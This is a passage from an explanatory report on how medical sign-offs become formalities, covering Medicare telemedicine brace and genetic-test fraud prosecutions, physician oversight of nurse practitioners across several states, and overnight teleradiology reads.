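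Government intervention could harm those patients. On June 13, 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a health advisory warning that disrupted access to prescription stimulants could increase the risk of injury and overdose. People who lose a legal supply may buy pills elsewhere. When prosecutors charged the company itself in December 2025, they referred patients to the same advisory and suggested asking their insurers for help finding a new provider. A patient whose only record was a short video call and a series of automatic refills may have had trouble persuading a new doctor to continue the drug.

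Cerebral's withdrawal was more gradual. For five months it kept renewing prescriptions for existing patients until it could transfer them to outside clinicians or switch them to a non-controlled drug. Prosecutors cannot always arrange a gradual withdrawal, particularly when executives are destroying evidence, but Cerebral's example is a reason to plan for the patients before making arrests.

Lesaca writes that when pharmacies across the country began refusing prescriptions from online-only platforms, the refusals also affected patients who benefited from remote care. A pharmacist can see that a prescription came from such a platform, but usually can't tell whether the psychiatrist spent an hour with the patient or 30 seconds on a refill message.

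## Telemedicine orders for braces and genetic tests

Done's customers wanted Adderall, but in another group of telemedicine cases, many patients had no use for the product. The usual products were orthotic braces, which support the back or a joint, and genetic tests for cancer risk. Companies wanted the doctor's signature so they could bill Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers elderly and disabled people.

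### What the signature is worth to a supplier

Medicare pays for a brace only if the patient needs it to treat an illness or injury and a licensed practitioner has ordered it, as prosecutors explained in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2024) of three software executives. Off-the-shelf braces need little adjustment, and anyone can buy them in a pharmacy. The order does not change the brace, but the supplier cannot bill the government without it. Laboratories need an order too, and their genetic tests sometimes cost more than $8,000 each, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Totten Announces Second Wave Of Enforcement In Nationwide Telemedicine Fraud*.

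The rule is supposed to stop sellers from deciding what Medicare buys. Patients are a weak check because they have little reason to refuse a brace they're told is free. Andrew Birge, then the top federal prosecutor in western Michigan, called medical practitioners "the professional backstop against these fraud schemes."

Medicare already had strict rules on telemedicine visits when most of these schemes began. Before the pandemic, it paid for a remote visit only if the patient lived in a rural area or one short of doctors and was in a medical office during a live video call (Copeland, 2022, *Telemedicine Scams*). Those limits did little to stop the schemes, because the companies made their money from the orders and did not need Medicare to pay for the visits.

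### From a cold call to a Medicare bill

*Fake Patients Got Braces Approved In Medicare Scheme* (Bolado, 2026) describes trial testimony from a federal health investigator who invented two patients to test an ordering system. A foreign call center pushed the supposed patient to accept several braces, and a doctor then signed the orders. According to the Justice Department's *Owner of Health Care Software Company Convicted of 1 Billion Dollar Medicare*, one order recorded tests that a doctor can only perform in person, though the doctor had never spoken to the investigator.

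Companies divided the work in different ways, but an order usually took this route:

1. A call center, often overseas, phoned Medicare patients, offered them braces or tests, and collected their insurance details.
2. A marketer or its software filled in the order form.
3. A telemedicine company put the form in front of a doctor or nurse practitioner whom it paid.
4. The practitioner signed it online, after a short phone call or none.
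5. The telemedicine company or the marketer sold the signed order to a brace supplier or laboratory.
6. The supplier or laboratory billed Medicare.

Sellers had chosen the product before the signer saw the form. In two Michigan cases described in the Justice Department's *Telemedicine Case Summaries*, prosecutors alleged that the forms already specified each patient's equipment and the supplier that would receive the order. A doctor would have no medical reason to care which company sold a brace.

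### Who paid whom

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for referring a patient to a service, or for ordering an item, that a federal health program covers. A company may pay a doctor for a real consultation, but these companies paid doctors for orders and then sold the orders to suppliers. Medicare does not cover items obtained through kickbacks, so a supplier that bought an order could not lawfully bill Medicare for the brace even if the patient needed it.

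Court cases have revealed prices at each stage.

| Payment | What it was for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine company to signer | One signed order | $20, to Dr. David Becerril |
| Marketer to telemedicine company | The signed orders for one patient | About $90, to Jean Wilson's companies |
| Brace supplier to order seller | One signed order | $125, then $150, in 2015 emails quoted by prosecutors |
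| Medicare to supplier | The braces on one order | A bill for $1,200.24 for a knee brace order |

The examples come from different schemes, so subtracting one row from another does not give anyone's profit. Becerril's case shows better how little the signer received. Miliambro's *Telehealth Medicare Fraud* reports that Becerril earned about $37,000, which at $20 an order is roughly 1,870 orders. Medicare paid more than $1.3 million for them, or about $700 each. Becerril spent an average of 26 seconds on an order, so all of them took him less than 14 hours. He never turned down an order for a patient he had no relationship with. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

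Wilson, a nurse practitioner who owned a telemedicine company, signed many of the prescriptions herself and paid other practitioners to sign the rest. Marketers bought the prescriptions and often resold them to brace companies and pharmacies, according to the Justice Department's *Telemedicine Company Owner and Author of Health Care Compliance Books Sentenced*. After her indictment, she wrote several books on health care compliance. In one, she warned that some people "will try to use you as a way to make them millions!" She was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2026.

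Some participants disguised the sales. Prosecutors alleged that invoices to one brace supplier listed "marketing and advertising," but the accompanying email called them invoices for doctors' orders.

### Laksonen and Operation Happy Clickers

Federal investigators in western Michigan named their inquiry Operation Happy Clickers, after the signers' habit of approving orders with little or no review. Richard Laksonen, a nurse practitioner from Ishpeming, had the largest known total of any signer. He pleaded guilty in August 2021 to making a false statement about health care, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal And Civil Enforcement Actions Against Medical Practitioners*.

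In one week, Laksonen signed about 335 files, each for a different patient. He took 18 seconds on average from opening a file to signing it, or about 100 minutes for the whole week. Ten minutes per file would have taken 56 hours. Many files covered several types of brace, so he often approved more than one item in those 18 seconds.

He attested that he had assessed the patients and that the orders were medically necessary, but he admitted that he typically signed without reviewing the records at all. Medicare paid over $5.7 million for the orders he approved, and the investigation found that many of the braces and tests were unnecessary.

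An investigator for a health insurer had warned Laksonen that the patients came from aggressive telemarketing, but he kept signing. The warning makes it hard to see him as a busy clinician who misunderstood the job. He could easily have checked it by phoning a few of the patients and asking whether they wanted a brace.

The charge suited the facts because Laksonen had made a specific claim about his own conduct, and he knew whether he had assessed anyone. In *Ruan*, by contrast, the dispute was over what the doctors believed about their authority to prescribe.

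Three doctors in the same operation settled civil claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who cause it to be falsely billed. Hugh Deery agreed to pay $301,140, Colleen Browne $42,000 and Mosab Deen $28,545. Prosecutors alleged that the doctors had ignored many warning signs. Recordings of the sales calls often contradicted the brace orders and the "examination" notes that the doctors signed. The marketer often proposed several braces for one patient, and the doctors were under pressure not to refuse.

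In November 2024, prosecutors announced settlements with five more doctors. Two of them, Theresa Kordish and Utibe Effiong, also pleaded guilty to making false statements and admitted approving most orders "in mere seconds." The settlements brought the total to nine signers and more than $10.5 million in alleged losses, about half of which involved Laksonen. The government had recovered just over $1 million through the civil settlements, and had accepted reduced amounts in almost all of them because the signers could not afford more. That is unsurprising if their pay was close to Becerril's $20 an order.

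### The DMERx platform

The signers in Michigan approved documents that other people had prepared. DMERx, an internet platform run by Gary Cox, produced such documents on a much larger scale. HealthSplash, a Kansas company owned by Brett Blackman, acquired DMERx in 2017. The business presented itself as a provider of documentation and compliance services for medical equipment suppliers.

The platform's software put patients' details into standard orders, and telemedicine companies paid practitioners to sign them. Suppliers and pharmacies used these orders to bill Medicare and other insurers more than $1 billion, of which the insurers paid more than $450 million. Suppliers billed for braces for more than 346,000 Medicare patients, an average of four each, according to the Salina Post's *Kansas man going to prison for $1B Medicare fraud scheme* (2026). For more than 1,200 people, they billed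 for at least 21 braces each.

Emails quoted in the indictment show how the executives allegedly shaped the wording. In October 2016, Cox told an employee to change the template from "Based on my conversation with and assessment of this patient" to "Based on my examination and assessment of this patient." He said everyone was trying to draw attention away from the use of telephone consultations. Eight days later, he told Blackman that a telemarketer wanted the reference to telemedicine removed because it could attract auditors, and Blackman approved.

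Even some of the platform's business partners objected to the forms. In January 2019 the owner of a telemedicine company complained that doctors could not answer the new questions "unless the patient is in the office." Two months later a practitioner signed a knee brace order that recorded the results of a pivot shift test the practitioner had not performed. In that test, an examiner moves the patient's leg by hand to see whether the knee gives way. The supplier billed Medicare $1,200.24 for the order.

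Doctors ordinarily use templates to avoid retyping true statements, but this one contained a detailed description of an examination that had not happened, and the signer only had to leave it unchanged. To an auditor, the order would have looked more carefully prepared than many honest doctors' notes.

Executives also had reason to know that many patients had received no consultation. In July 2018, a HealthSplash vice president forwarded an email reporting that many patients of one telemedicine company had never received a call. When a supplier complained that a telemedicine company was not "getting the patients scripted within 24 hours," the same vice president referred the supplier to another company.

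Juries convicted Cox in June 2025 and Blackman in spring 2026 of conspiring to commit fraud, pay kickbacks and make false statements. Cox was sentenced in December 2025 to 15 years in prison and ordered to repay more than $452 million, according to the Justice Department's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy*. Blackman was sentenced to 19 years in October 2026.

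### Federal operations and the 2022 alert

The government brought many of the earlier cases in three national operations:

- **Brace Yourself** (April 2019) targeted brace orders, and the Justice Department estimates that it saved Medicare more than $1.9 billion on braces over the next 20 months.
- **Double Helix** (September 2019) targeted genetic tests for cancer, with charges against 35 people.
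- **Rubber Stamp** (September 2020) covered telemedicine schemes with over $4.5 billion in false billings, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Operation Rubber Stamp*.

The savings figure is the department's own estimate and must depend on a guess about what Medicare would otherwise have spent. If it is roughly right, the effect went far beyond the defendants' own orders. During Rubber Stamp, Medicare also revoked the billing privileges of more than 250 medical professionals, which stops a signer faster than a criminal trial does. Those charged included Toni De Lanoy, who had been the compliance officer for the DMERx business.

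Copeland calls the inspector general's July 2022 fraud alert on telemedicine companies an "extraordinary step." The alert addressed practitioners, whom these companies needed to recruit. A doctor who accepts an offer from such a company today will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known what the work involved.

Sentences in such cases have continued through 2026. On October 23, Christopher Harwood, owner of the telemedicine company TelevisitMD, was sentenced to 20 years in prison for a conspiracy that billed Medicare $46.2 million, according to The Ritz Herald's *Telemedicine Owner Sentenced to 20 Years for $46.2 Million Medicare Fraud*. He had paid doctors to approve orders, sold the orders to suppliers and laboratories, and owned several brace suppliers. Watkins (2026), in *Pitfalls and Traps for Fraud in Telemedicine*, argues that Harwood's guilty plea should not alarm telemedicine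 companies that follow the rules. That seems right, since a company that pays for real consultations and does not sell orders runs a very different business.

### Signers who relied on the records

A signer's natural defense is that he relied on the records he received, as doctors constantly do. A radiologist does not repeat the family doctor's examination before reading a scan, and a specialist may accept a nurse's account of the patient's history. If the form describes knee pain and failed treatments, a doctor might reasonably think that approving a brace is low-risk.

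Some companies did mislead their signers. In a New Jersey case, prosecutors alleged that telemedicine executives told doctors that "nurses" had already taken the patients' histories and found the treatment appropriate. The supposed nurses were in the Philippines, were not licensed in the United States, and generally had not spoken to the patients. A doctor who believed the executives would have been careless to sign without calling the patient, but he would also have been deceived.

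The defense works only for someone who read the records. Laksonen usually had not read them, and nobody can evaluate a medical history and several braces in 18 seconds. The defense also cannot excuse a false statement about the signer's own actions. An order that begins "Based on my examination" is false if the signer examined nobody, even if the rest of the file is accurate. In the Michigan settlements, prosecutors added that the doctors could have listened to the recorded sales calls, and that if they had, they would have realized that telemarketers, not medical staff, were speaking to the patients.

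A doctor who sincerely trusted the paperwork may still be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as actual knowledge. This makes a civil case easier to prove than a criminal one. The Michigan doctors settled without a court ruling on whether they were liable, so their cases did not test whether trusting the paperwork is a defense.

### Why the requirement stopped so little

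Companies paid little for a signature compared with what Medicare paid for the order. If Medicare paid $700 and a signer accepted $20, a company could easily afford to replace anyone who refused. The companies needed only a few willing practitioners, since one person could approve orders for hundreds of patients a week in their spare time. Renita Brown, an Alabama doctor charged in 2022, allegedly signed over 7,800 orders in about ten months for braces that somebody else had selected.

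The signers also had no relationship with the patients. Becerril approved orders for people who had died and for braces on limbs that patients no longer had. A patient's regular doctor would have noticed either mistake immediately, but the companies had no reason to ask that doctor. Copeland considers having Medicare refuse to pay for equipment and expensive tests unless the practitioner already has a relationship with the patient that began in person. She prefers changing how Medicare enrolls providers and pays claims, because she thinks this would prevent fraud while cutting off fewer patients from remote care.

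Medicare generally does not cover genetic tests solely to screen for cancer, and it pays for most hereditary tests only once in a lifetime. Copeland cites a public-private antifraud partnership's warning that Medicare might refuse to pay for a hereditary test a patient needs for treatment because it has already paid for a useless one.

Medicare treated the signed order as evidence that the patient needed the item. In September 2018, a supplier asked Medicare to reconsider a claim and attached a DMERx order as "exam notes" to prove medical necessity. The order was supposed to result from a medical judgment, but here it was also the only proof that anyone had made one. Prosecutors also alleged that many of the orders bought by Brian Tisdale, who owned two equipment companies, carried the signatures of practitioners who knew nothing about them.

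Medicare had information that the signers lacked. A practitioner who opened one file could not see how many braces other practitioners had already ordered for the same person, but every bill went to Medicare or to an insurer working for it. Questioning a patient's twenty-first brace does not require medical training. The Michigan investigation began when federal investigators examined Medicare's data on these products, but by then the program had already paid for the orders.

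## Physician chart review of nurse practitioners

Richard Laksonen, who approved brace orders in 18 seconds, was a nurse practitioner, a nurse licensed to do much of a doctor's work. In many states, nurse practitioners can do that work only under an agreement with a doctor, who may have to read some of their patient records afterwards. Laksonen's patients never got a professional judgment, but an ordinary nurse practitioner examines the patient and makes one before any doctor gets involved. If the doctor then never opens the records, the patient loses a second opinion.

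### What the agreement covers

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training. In Florida, they may prescribe drugs, order tests, treat certain uncomplicated illnesses and monitor patients with stable chronic diseases (Florida Statutes, *Licensure of advanced practice registered nurses; fees; controlled substance prescribing*, 2024).

A collaboration agreement names a doctor, called the collaborating or supervising physician, and sets out how the doctor and nurse practitioner will consult. It usually also lists the drugs and treatments the nurse practitioner may order. The doctor does not normally approve individual decisions. In New York, for example, no doctor has to co-sign a nurse practitioner's orders or charts, according to the New York State Education Department's *General Information Concerning Collaboration with Physicians* (2013). The doctor signs the agreement,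 and that one signature can cover thousands of later visits.

In chart review, a doctor reads a sample of the nurse's records after the fact, so the doctor can't stop a treatment the way a lawyer can stop a lawsuit by refusing to sign it. A doctor who reads a chart at the end of March may notice that the nurse prescribed the wrong antibiotic at the beginning of the month. The doctor can correct the nurse's habits and perhaps have the patient called back, but the patient has probably finished the pills. Limits written into the law or the agreement do apply before treatment. Florida, for instance, restricts most nurse practitioners to a seven-day supply when they prescribe Schedule II drugs.

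Fewer states now require these agreements. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners counts 27 states, plus Washington, D.C., with "full practice," in which nurse practitioners work without a doctor's oversight (Cortigiano, *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*, 2026). *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) gave the number as 21.

Some states have kept the agreement as a kind of apprenticeship. Since September 2026, Wisconsin nurses can apply to practice independently after 3,840 hours of clinical nursing and then 3,840 hours of advanced practice, according to the National Law Review's *Wisconsin's APRN Modernization Act* (2026). During the advanced practice hours, they work with a doctor or dentist who is immediately available and accepts responsibility for their actions. Even after that, Medicare's billing rules may require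 a doctor, according to Reynolds (2026) in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians, but Medicare billing may still require*.

### Four states' rules

States that require an agreement differ widely in what they expect the doctor to do.

| State | Charts the doctor must read | Required contact | Records for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | At least 20 percent, plus every case involving a controlled substance | Availability at all times and a visit to any remote site every 30 days | The written protocol, on request |
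| New York | Some at least every three months, with no set number | Whatever the agreement provides | The agreement, on inspection |
| North Carolina | No set number | Continuous availability, with monthly meetings for six months and then one every six months | Signed records of meetings, kept for five years |
| Florida | No set number | Whatever the protocol provides | A notice that the protocol exists |

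Tennessee's rules are the most demanding of the four. The Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' October 2016 *FAQ* also requires the doctor to review a case personally if the patient asks or if a prescription falls outside the protocol. The doctor must do this within ten days of the examination and certify the review in the patient's chart. *Nurse Practitioner Collaboration Requirements in Tennessee*, a 2026 summary by Zivian Health, a vendor in this market, still gives the 20 percent figure. It adds that up to ten of the year's site visits may take place by video, which leaves about two in person.

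Suppose a Tennessee nurse practitioner sees 20 patients a day for 20 days a month. The doctor must read at least 80 of those 400 charts, which takes four hours at three minutes each. A doctor who spends ten seconds on each chart will finish in about 13 minutes and can report the same percentage. The FAQ doesn't specify who picks the charts, so a nurse practitioner who chooses them could leave out the doubtful cases. Tennessee also sets no maximum number of nurse practitioners per doctor. With ten of them, reading the charts at three minutes each would take the doctor a full working week every month.

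New York lets the nurse practitioner and the doctor decide how many charts to review, and they may consider the nurse's experience and the kind of patients. This is sensible when both take the job seriously, but a pair who want to do almost nothing could agree on a handful of charts a quarter. If the two disagree about a patient's treatment, the doctor's view prevails unless their agreement provides otherwise. The requirement ends after 3,600 hours of practice, a little under two years of full-time work, according to guidance from the New York State Education Department.

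North Carolina's rules emphasize discussion between the nurse and doctor. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance Standards for a Collaborative Practice Agreement* requires them to write a plan for evaluating care for at least one common clinical problem, meet to discuss it, and record any changes they recommend. Discussing why a nurse keeps choosing a particular drug may well teach more than having a doctor initial 80 charts. But the meetings don't have to be in person, as the vendor Single Aim Health notes, and after the first six months only two a year are required. The nurse must also consult the doctor at least every 90 days about some long-term prescriptions of opioids and similar drugs at pain practices. This is closer to a check on treatment, because the doctor can object before the next prescription.

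In Florida, the nurse and doctor decide whether the doctor will read any charts. The doctor must notify the medical board of the agreement, under Florida Statutes' *Formal supervisory relationships, standing orders, and established protocols; notice; standards*. But the nursing board no longer receives or reviews the protocols, according to Turitzin (2026), in *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Florida NP?*. The state can therefore know which doctor has agreed to supervise a nurse without knowing the terms.

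### The market for collaborating physicians

A nurse practitioner who works in a hospital or a doctor's office can usually ask a doctor there to sign the agreement. One who opens an independent clinic has to find a doctor, and several companies sell introductions. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *IV Hydration/Therapy Position Statement* (2026) names three examples, "Collaborating MD's/DO's," "APRNMatch" and "NP Collaborator." It describes an arrangement in which the nurse pays the company for access to a doctor or to be assigned one, and the doctor receives payment through the company. The nurse and the doctor still have to sign an agreement that meets the state's rules.

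Registering the relationship can be very quick. In Tennessee, a nurse who prescribes controlled substances enters the doctor's driver's license number in the state's prescription database. At the next login, the doctor sees a list of pending relationships and can approve them all from one screen. The doctor can also see which controlled drugs each supervised nurse has prescribed, but only by running a report. That report could reveal the kind of pattern that lets pharmacists spot a pill mill.

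Brent Walker, a lawyer for the Medical Association of Georgia, told state legislators about a "sham that you bought online for $500 or $1,000 a month" (Rocha, 2026, *Nurses warn that new interpretation of Georgia law will mean less care*). Walker was arguing against these arrangements, so his figures may not be typical.

They are still useful for a rough calculation. At $150 an hour, $500 buys three hours and 20 minutes of a doctor's time, and $1,000 buys twice that. The four hours of chart reading in the Tennessee example would cost $600, not counting the site visit or the company's share. A fee in Walker's range could therefore pay for a modest amount of real supervision, at least for a nurse in a state with lighter rules. But the nurse's bill would look the same if the doctor provided only a name and did no supervision.

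A flat monthly fee rewards the doctor for doing as little as possible, since every hour spent on charts lowers the hourly rate. The supervised nurse pays the fee, so a doctor who criticizes the nurse's work or insists on slower visits may lose it to a more relaxed colleague, much as the telemedicine companies could replace a doctor who refused to sign brace orders. An important difference is that most of these nurses run clinics that treat people who came for care, and many presumably want good advice.

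### Georgia's attempt to stop the payments

Georgia law has long prohibited doctors from being employees of the nurses they supervise, with exceptions for certain institutions. In its May 2026 statement, the state's medical board applied this prohibition to doctors who receive compensation "of any kind" from a nurse or a nurse-owned company for supervising, even if the payment goes through a matching company. The board also restated its expectations of the doctor, which include reviewing records every quarter, making a documented visit to observe the nurse at least once a year, and having a specialty comparable to the nurse's.

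Tara Taylor, the executive director of Georgia's nursing board, told legislators that doctors had ended supervision agreements with nurses or were considering it, and that nurses cannot legally practice without one. She called payment the "foundation" of the agreements and worried about clinics in rural areas with few doctors. Jeremy Bonfini, who heads the state medical association, replied that the guidance did not prohibit payment for supervision. That is hard to reconcile with the guidance's wording, and Rocha notes that Bonfini did not address why a doctor would supervise unpaid.

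The board softened its position within weeks. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *Public Notice Regarding Position Statement* (2026) described the May document as preliminary guidance. In June, the board said it was not ending any active agreements and aimed to combat paid arrangements without "meaningful collaboration" (Georgia Composite Medical Board, 2026). It promised to examine relationships more closely when it approves agreements. The board has denied roughly 6.6 percent of the agreements submitted, according to the American Med Spa Association's *New Georgia Medical Board Statement on IV Therapy Statement* (2026).

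The board's executive director, Jason Jones, described a real problem with supervisors who lived out of state, worked outside their specialty or kept "ghost offices" where nobody practiced medicine. But banning payment would probably remove conscientious supervisors too, because reading charts and visiting clinics takes time. New York has a more workable rule, which lets a nurse pay fair market value for the doctor's services, such as chart review and consultation, but prohibits paying a percentage of the nurse's income or paying for referrals. This at least ties the money to work, although somebody would have to check that the doctor did it.

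### The North Carolina survey

The most detailed recent figures on what supervisors do come from a survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina. Nurse practitioners Jennifer Perry, who practices in urgent care, and Chandra Speight, a professor at East Carolina University, conducted the survey and presented it at the AANP's annual meeting. *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, an article in the urgent care journal JUCM, summarizes the results.

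| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The supervising physician was never at the same site in the previous six months | 34.8% |
| They rarely saw the supervising physician | 9.8% |
| The supervising physician never reviewed their care plans or clinical notes | 45.2% |
| They could rarely or never discuss patient care during encounters | 30.8% |
| They never conducted shared visits with the supervising physician | 64.9% |
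| They did not share a patient panel, meaning a common list of patients | Over 71% |
| They disagreed that having a supervising physician "is beneficial to my ability to practice effectively" | 59.8% |

Most of the answers in the table describe arrangements that could be legal, because North Carolina doesn't require the doctor to share a site with the nurse or read a set number of charts. The most troubling figure is the 30.8 percent who could rarely or never discuss a patient with the doctor during a visit, because the state does require continuous availability by phone or in person. Whether this figure shows violations depends on how respondents understood the question, since a nurse who could have called but found it impractical with a patient in the room might have given the same answer.

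JUCM's summary omits the response rate and how Perry and Speight chose the sample. Nurses who resent paying for supervision may have been more likely to respond, and nobody asked the supervising doctors for their version. JUCM also assumes that the 40 percent who did not call the supervisor unhelpful probably found the supervisor beneficial, but some may have had no opinion.

In a survey covering 24 states that Bobby Lowery of East Carolina University presented in 2013, 60.9 percent of nurse practitioners said a doctor's oversight had no effect on safety at their practice, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These are opinions about safety, and nurse practitioners have a professional interest in independence. They might also not know about errors that a better supervisor would have found.

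Rudner and Kung asked Florida nurse practitioners more concrete questions in an anonymous online survey: how much of the time a doctor was on site, what percentage of their records the doctor reviewed, and what percentage of their patients required a consultation. On average, those with more experience had less oversight, but some with no experience had no oversight, while some with more than 20 years had a great deal. Men also had fewer of their records reviewed than women did. If doctors were directing their attention to the nurses most likely to need it, oversight should have followed experience much more closely.

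Neither the Florida nor the North Carolina survey measured what doctors found in the charts they read. A doctor with a high review rate could have caught several dangerous prescriptions or just clicked through the records at the end of the month. To tell the difference, researchers would have to count the corrections and check whether the nurse practitioner's later treatment changed.

### Discipline for supervisors

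Medical boards can discipline doctors for poor supervision. Tennessee's board warns that a doctor may face discipline if a supervised nurse's practice violates the state's medical law, and that the doctor's duty extends beyond the charts in the 20 percent sample. In the North Carolina Medical Board's *Supervision of midlevel practitioners*, an article from about 2008, the board's president wrote that it "frequently" acted in cases where supervision of nurse practitioners or physician assistants was an issue. He gave no totals, so it is unclear what share of poor supervisors the board acted against, but his account is a reason not to assume that discipline is rare.

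In many of those cases, the board disciplined doctors for keeping too few records of their meetings with the clinicians they supervised, or for lacking documents that defined what those clinicians could do. An inspector can easily establish such violations, but proving that a doctor read a chart badly takes another doctor's opinion. As a result, supervisors may learn to document their meetings thoroughly even if the meetings accomplish little.

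In one case that did involve the quality of care, a physician assistant failed to diagnose an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and the patient later died. The supervising doctor had signed off on the diagnosis. The board sent both of them public letters of concern, a milder response than suspending a license. Chart review is inherently limited because the chart contains only what the first clinician noticed and wrote down. Careful reading can reveal a conclusion that does not fit the recorded symptoms, but it can't replace a physical examination of the abdomen.

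The North Carolina board had also begun random audits, half by mail and half through visits by investigators. Practices could usually correct deficiencies before facing discipline.

Criminal cases tend to involve more than neglected charts. For example, Ruan and Couch's pain clinic had billed nurse practitioners' visits as Couch's own. A supervisor who only fails to read records has usually not billed anyone for reading them, so prosecutors have no obvious false claim.

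### When the signature goes

If chart review protects patients, patients should do worse after a state stops requiring nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a physician. A good test would follow patients before and after the change and compare them with patients in states that kept the requirement. Asking nurses or doctors whether they like the system would not show whether it protects patients.

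New Jersey would make an interesting case because it waived its requirement for certain advanced practice nurses during an emergency declared in 2020, then made the change permanent in 2026 for qualifying nurses in primary and behavioral care. WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Eliminating Practice Restrictions for Most Advanced Practice Nurses* (2026) quotes the governor citing staff shortages, cost and access to care as reasons. After roughly six years without the requirement, legislators were evidently not alarmed. But they might not have noticed a small increase in missed diagnoses, and the pandemic changed medical care in so many other ways that a simple comparison with 2019 would mean little.

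Medical associations argue that independence has other drawbacks. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, cites a study that found many nurse practitioners who practice autonomously in Florida had set up specialty practices and other services that state law does not allow them to offer independently. AMA's *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?* adds that 89 percent of nurse practitioners nationally are trained and certified in primary care, but only a quarter to a third work in it.

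This is a fair challenge to the claim that independent nurses will fill the shortage of family doctors, and it suggests that Florida enforces its limits poorly. It does not show that these nurses' patients fared worse, or that a supervising doctor with no duty to read any charts would have protected them. The study itself recommends stricter enforcement of the existing limits, which would not require restoring the agreements.

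### A fee for a name or for advice

The least flattering view of these agreements is that nurses must pay a doctor who contributes only a name. *Doctor Supervision Regs Unconstitutional In NC, Nurse Says* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that the owner of several North Carolina menopause clinics made a similar complaint in a September 2026 lawsuit, calling the state's rules arbitrary, costly and unconstitutional. The criticism has some support, since no supervisor had read the notes of 45.2 percent of the nurses surveyed. North Carolina also requires the agreement for a nurse's whole career, according to AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025), so a nurse with 25 years of experience needs a supervisor just as a new graduate does.

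A more generous view is that the agreement gives the nurse practitioner access to an adviser. A nurse practitioner who sees a strange rash may call the doctor, describe it and change the treatment within five minutes. Because the call happens while the patient is still there, it can prevent a mistake that chart review would only find later. If the notes don't mention the call, an auditor who counts reviewed charts will miss it, though it may have been the doctor's most useful work that month.

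The AMA's own survey of 502 nurse practitioners supports this view to some extent. Smith (2026), in *NPs, PAs cite high satisfaction with physician-led care*, reports that large majorities were happy to work in teams led by doctors. According to the AMA's *Survey Insights*, they valued mentorship and help with both complex and routine cases. The AMA also found that 35 percent had changed specialty at least once, typically without formal training in the new field, and that many relied on doctors to learn on the job.

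The AMA campaigns for laws that require doctors' involvement, so its survey deserves the same caution as the nurses' surveys. Nationally, 95 percent of respondents reported working in a doctor-led team, although more than half the states no longer require an agreement. The AMA used a broad definition, counting anyone with a collaborating physician as part of such a team. Still, the figure suggests that most nurse practitioners have a doctor to consult whether or not the law requires it, which weakens the case for such laws.

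The law mainly affects nurse practitioners who work alone. A doctor who answers the phone and knows the field is probably worth paying for, especially in their first years or after a change of specialty. New York's 3,600-hour limit fits that purpose better than a career-long requirement, though it does nothing for an experienced nurse who changes fields. A stranger from a matching service could also fill the role, if the nurse actually calls. To check whether nurses call, a state could ask for a log of consultations that records the question, the answer and what the nurse did next. The log would be harder to fake convincingly than a percentage of reviewed charts, and a doctor who received no questions from a new nurse in six months would have an obvious reason to call.

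## Overnight and offshore radiology reads

A doctor who reviews a nurse practitioner's chart sees only what the nurse practitioner wrote, but a second radiologist can examine the same X-ray or scan as the first. Many hospitals rely on this for images taken at night. One radiologist interprets the image remotely so that treatment can start, and another signs the official report in the morning. If the second radiologist reads only the first one's text, the patient gets only one radiologist's opinion, even though two have put their names to it.

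### From the night scan to the morning signature

Suppose a patient reaches a small hospital at 2 a.m. with a neck injury, and no radiologist is in the building. The usual sequence is:

1. A technologist takes the scan and sends the images to a teleradiology company, which interprets images remotely.
2. A radiologist there, who may be at home in another state or in a country where it is daytime, sends back a preliminary read, a first interpretation for immediate use.
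3. The emergency doctor treats the patient on the basis of that read.
4. In the morning, the hospital's own radiologist opens the same images and signs the final read, which confirms or replaces the preliminary one.
5. If the two reads differ in a way that matters, someone has to contact the emergency doctor or the patient.

Teaching hospitals often use the same process, with residents (doctors still training in radiology) doing the overnight reads. The senior radiologist who signs in the morning has an extra reason to look closely, because finding a resident's mistakes is part of teaching them.

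Even a careful final read can come too late. AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* describes a Georgia case in which a remote radiologist's preliminary report on David Bochenek noted only "degenerative changes." An emergency doctor then removed the collar protecting his neck. Bochenek was quadriplegic within hours and died nearly three years later. The hospital radiologist's final report differed from the preliminary one, so the second reading was evidently more than a formality, but the emergency doctor had already acted on the first. This account comes from the lawyers for Bochenek's estate, and we can't tell from one lawsuit how often this happens.

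### Medicare's rule on reads done abroad

Medicare does not pay for most services performed outside the United States. In February 2007, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, clarified in *Services Not Provided Within United States* that this includes any medical service "(or a portion of it)" that an American provider subcontracts to someone abroad. The clarification applied from November 2006. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, quoted an example from the revised manual in which a radiologist who practices in India analyzes an American patient's images. Medicare will pay neither the radiologist nor the American facility for that analysis.

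The magazine thought the rule would stop the Sydney and Zurich offices of Nighthawk Radiology Services, then the dominant American teleradiology firm, from doing final reads for Medicare patients. Preliminary reads could continue, because Medicare was not paying for them. Diagnostic Imaging reported in another article that night services earned most of their money from preliminary reads. A hospital could therefore pay for a preliminary read from Sydney out of its own budget and bill Medicare for a final read done in the United States.

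Medicare does not pay for a final read done outside the US, even if the radiologist is licensed in every state. The license matters more to the patient. When the morning signature is nominal, a patient whose scan was read by a US-licensed radiologist abroad loses the second opinion. If the overseas reader has no US license, the patient gets no judgment from anyone whom an American state has examined and can discipline.

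As worded, the rule also discourages a nominal final read. If the overseas radiologist interpreted the scan and the American one only signed, at least part of the service took place abroad, and the hospital should not bill Medicare for it. But to enforce this, someone would have to find out that the American radiologist hadn't read the scan. The general exclusion for foreign services was still in place when the Social Security Administration (2024) cited it in its instructions.

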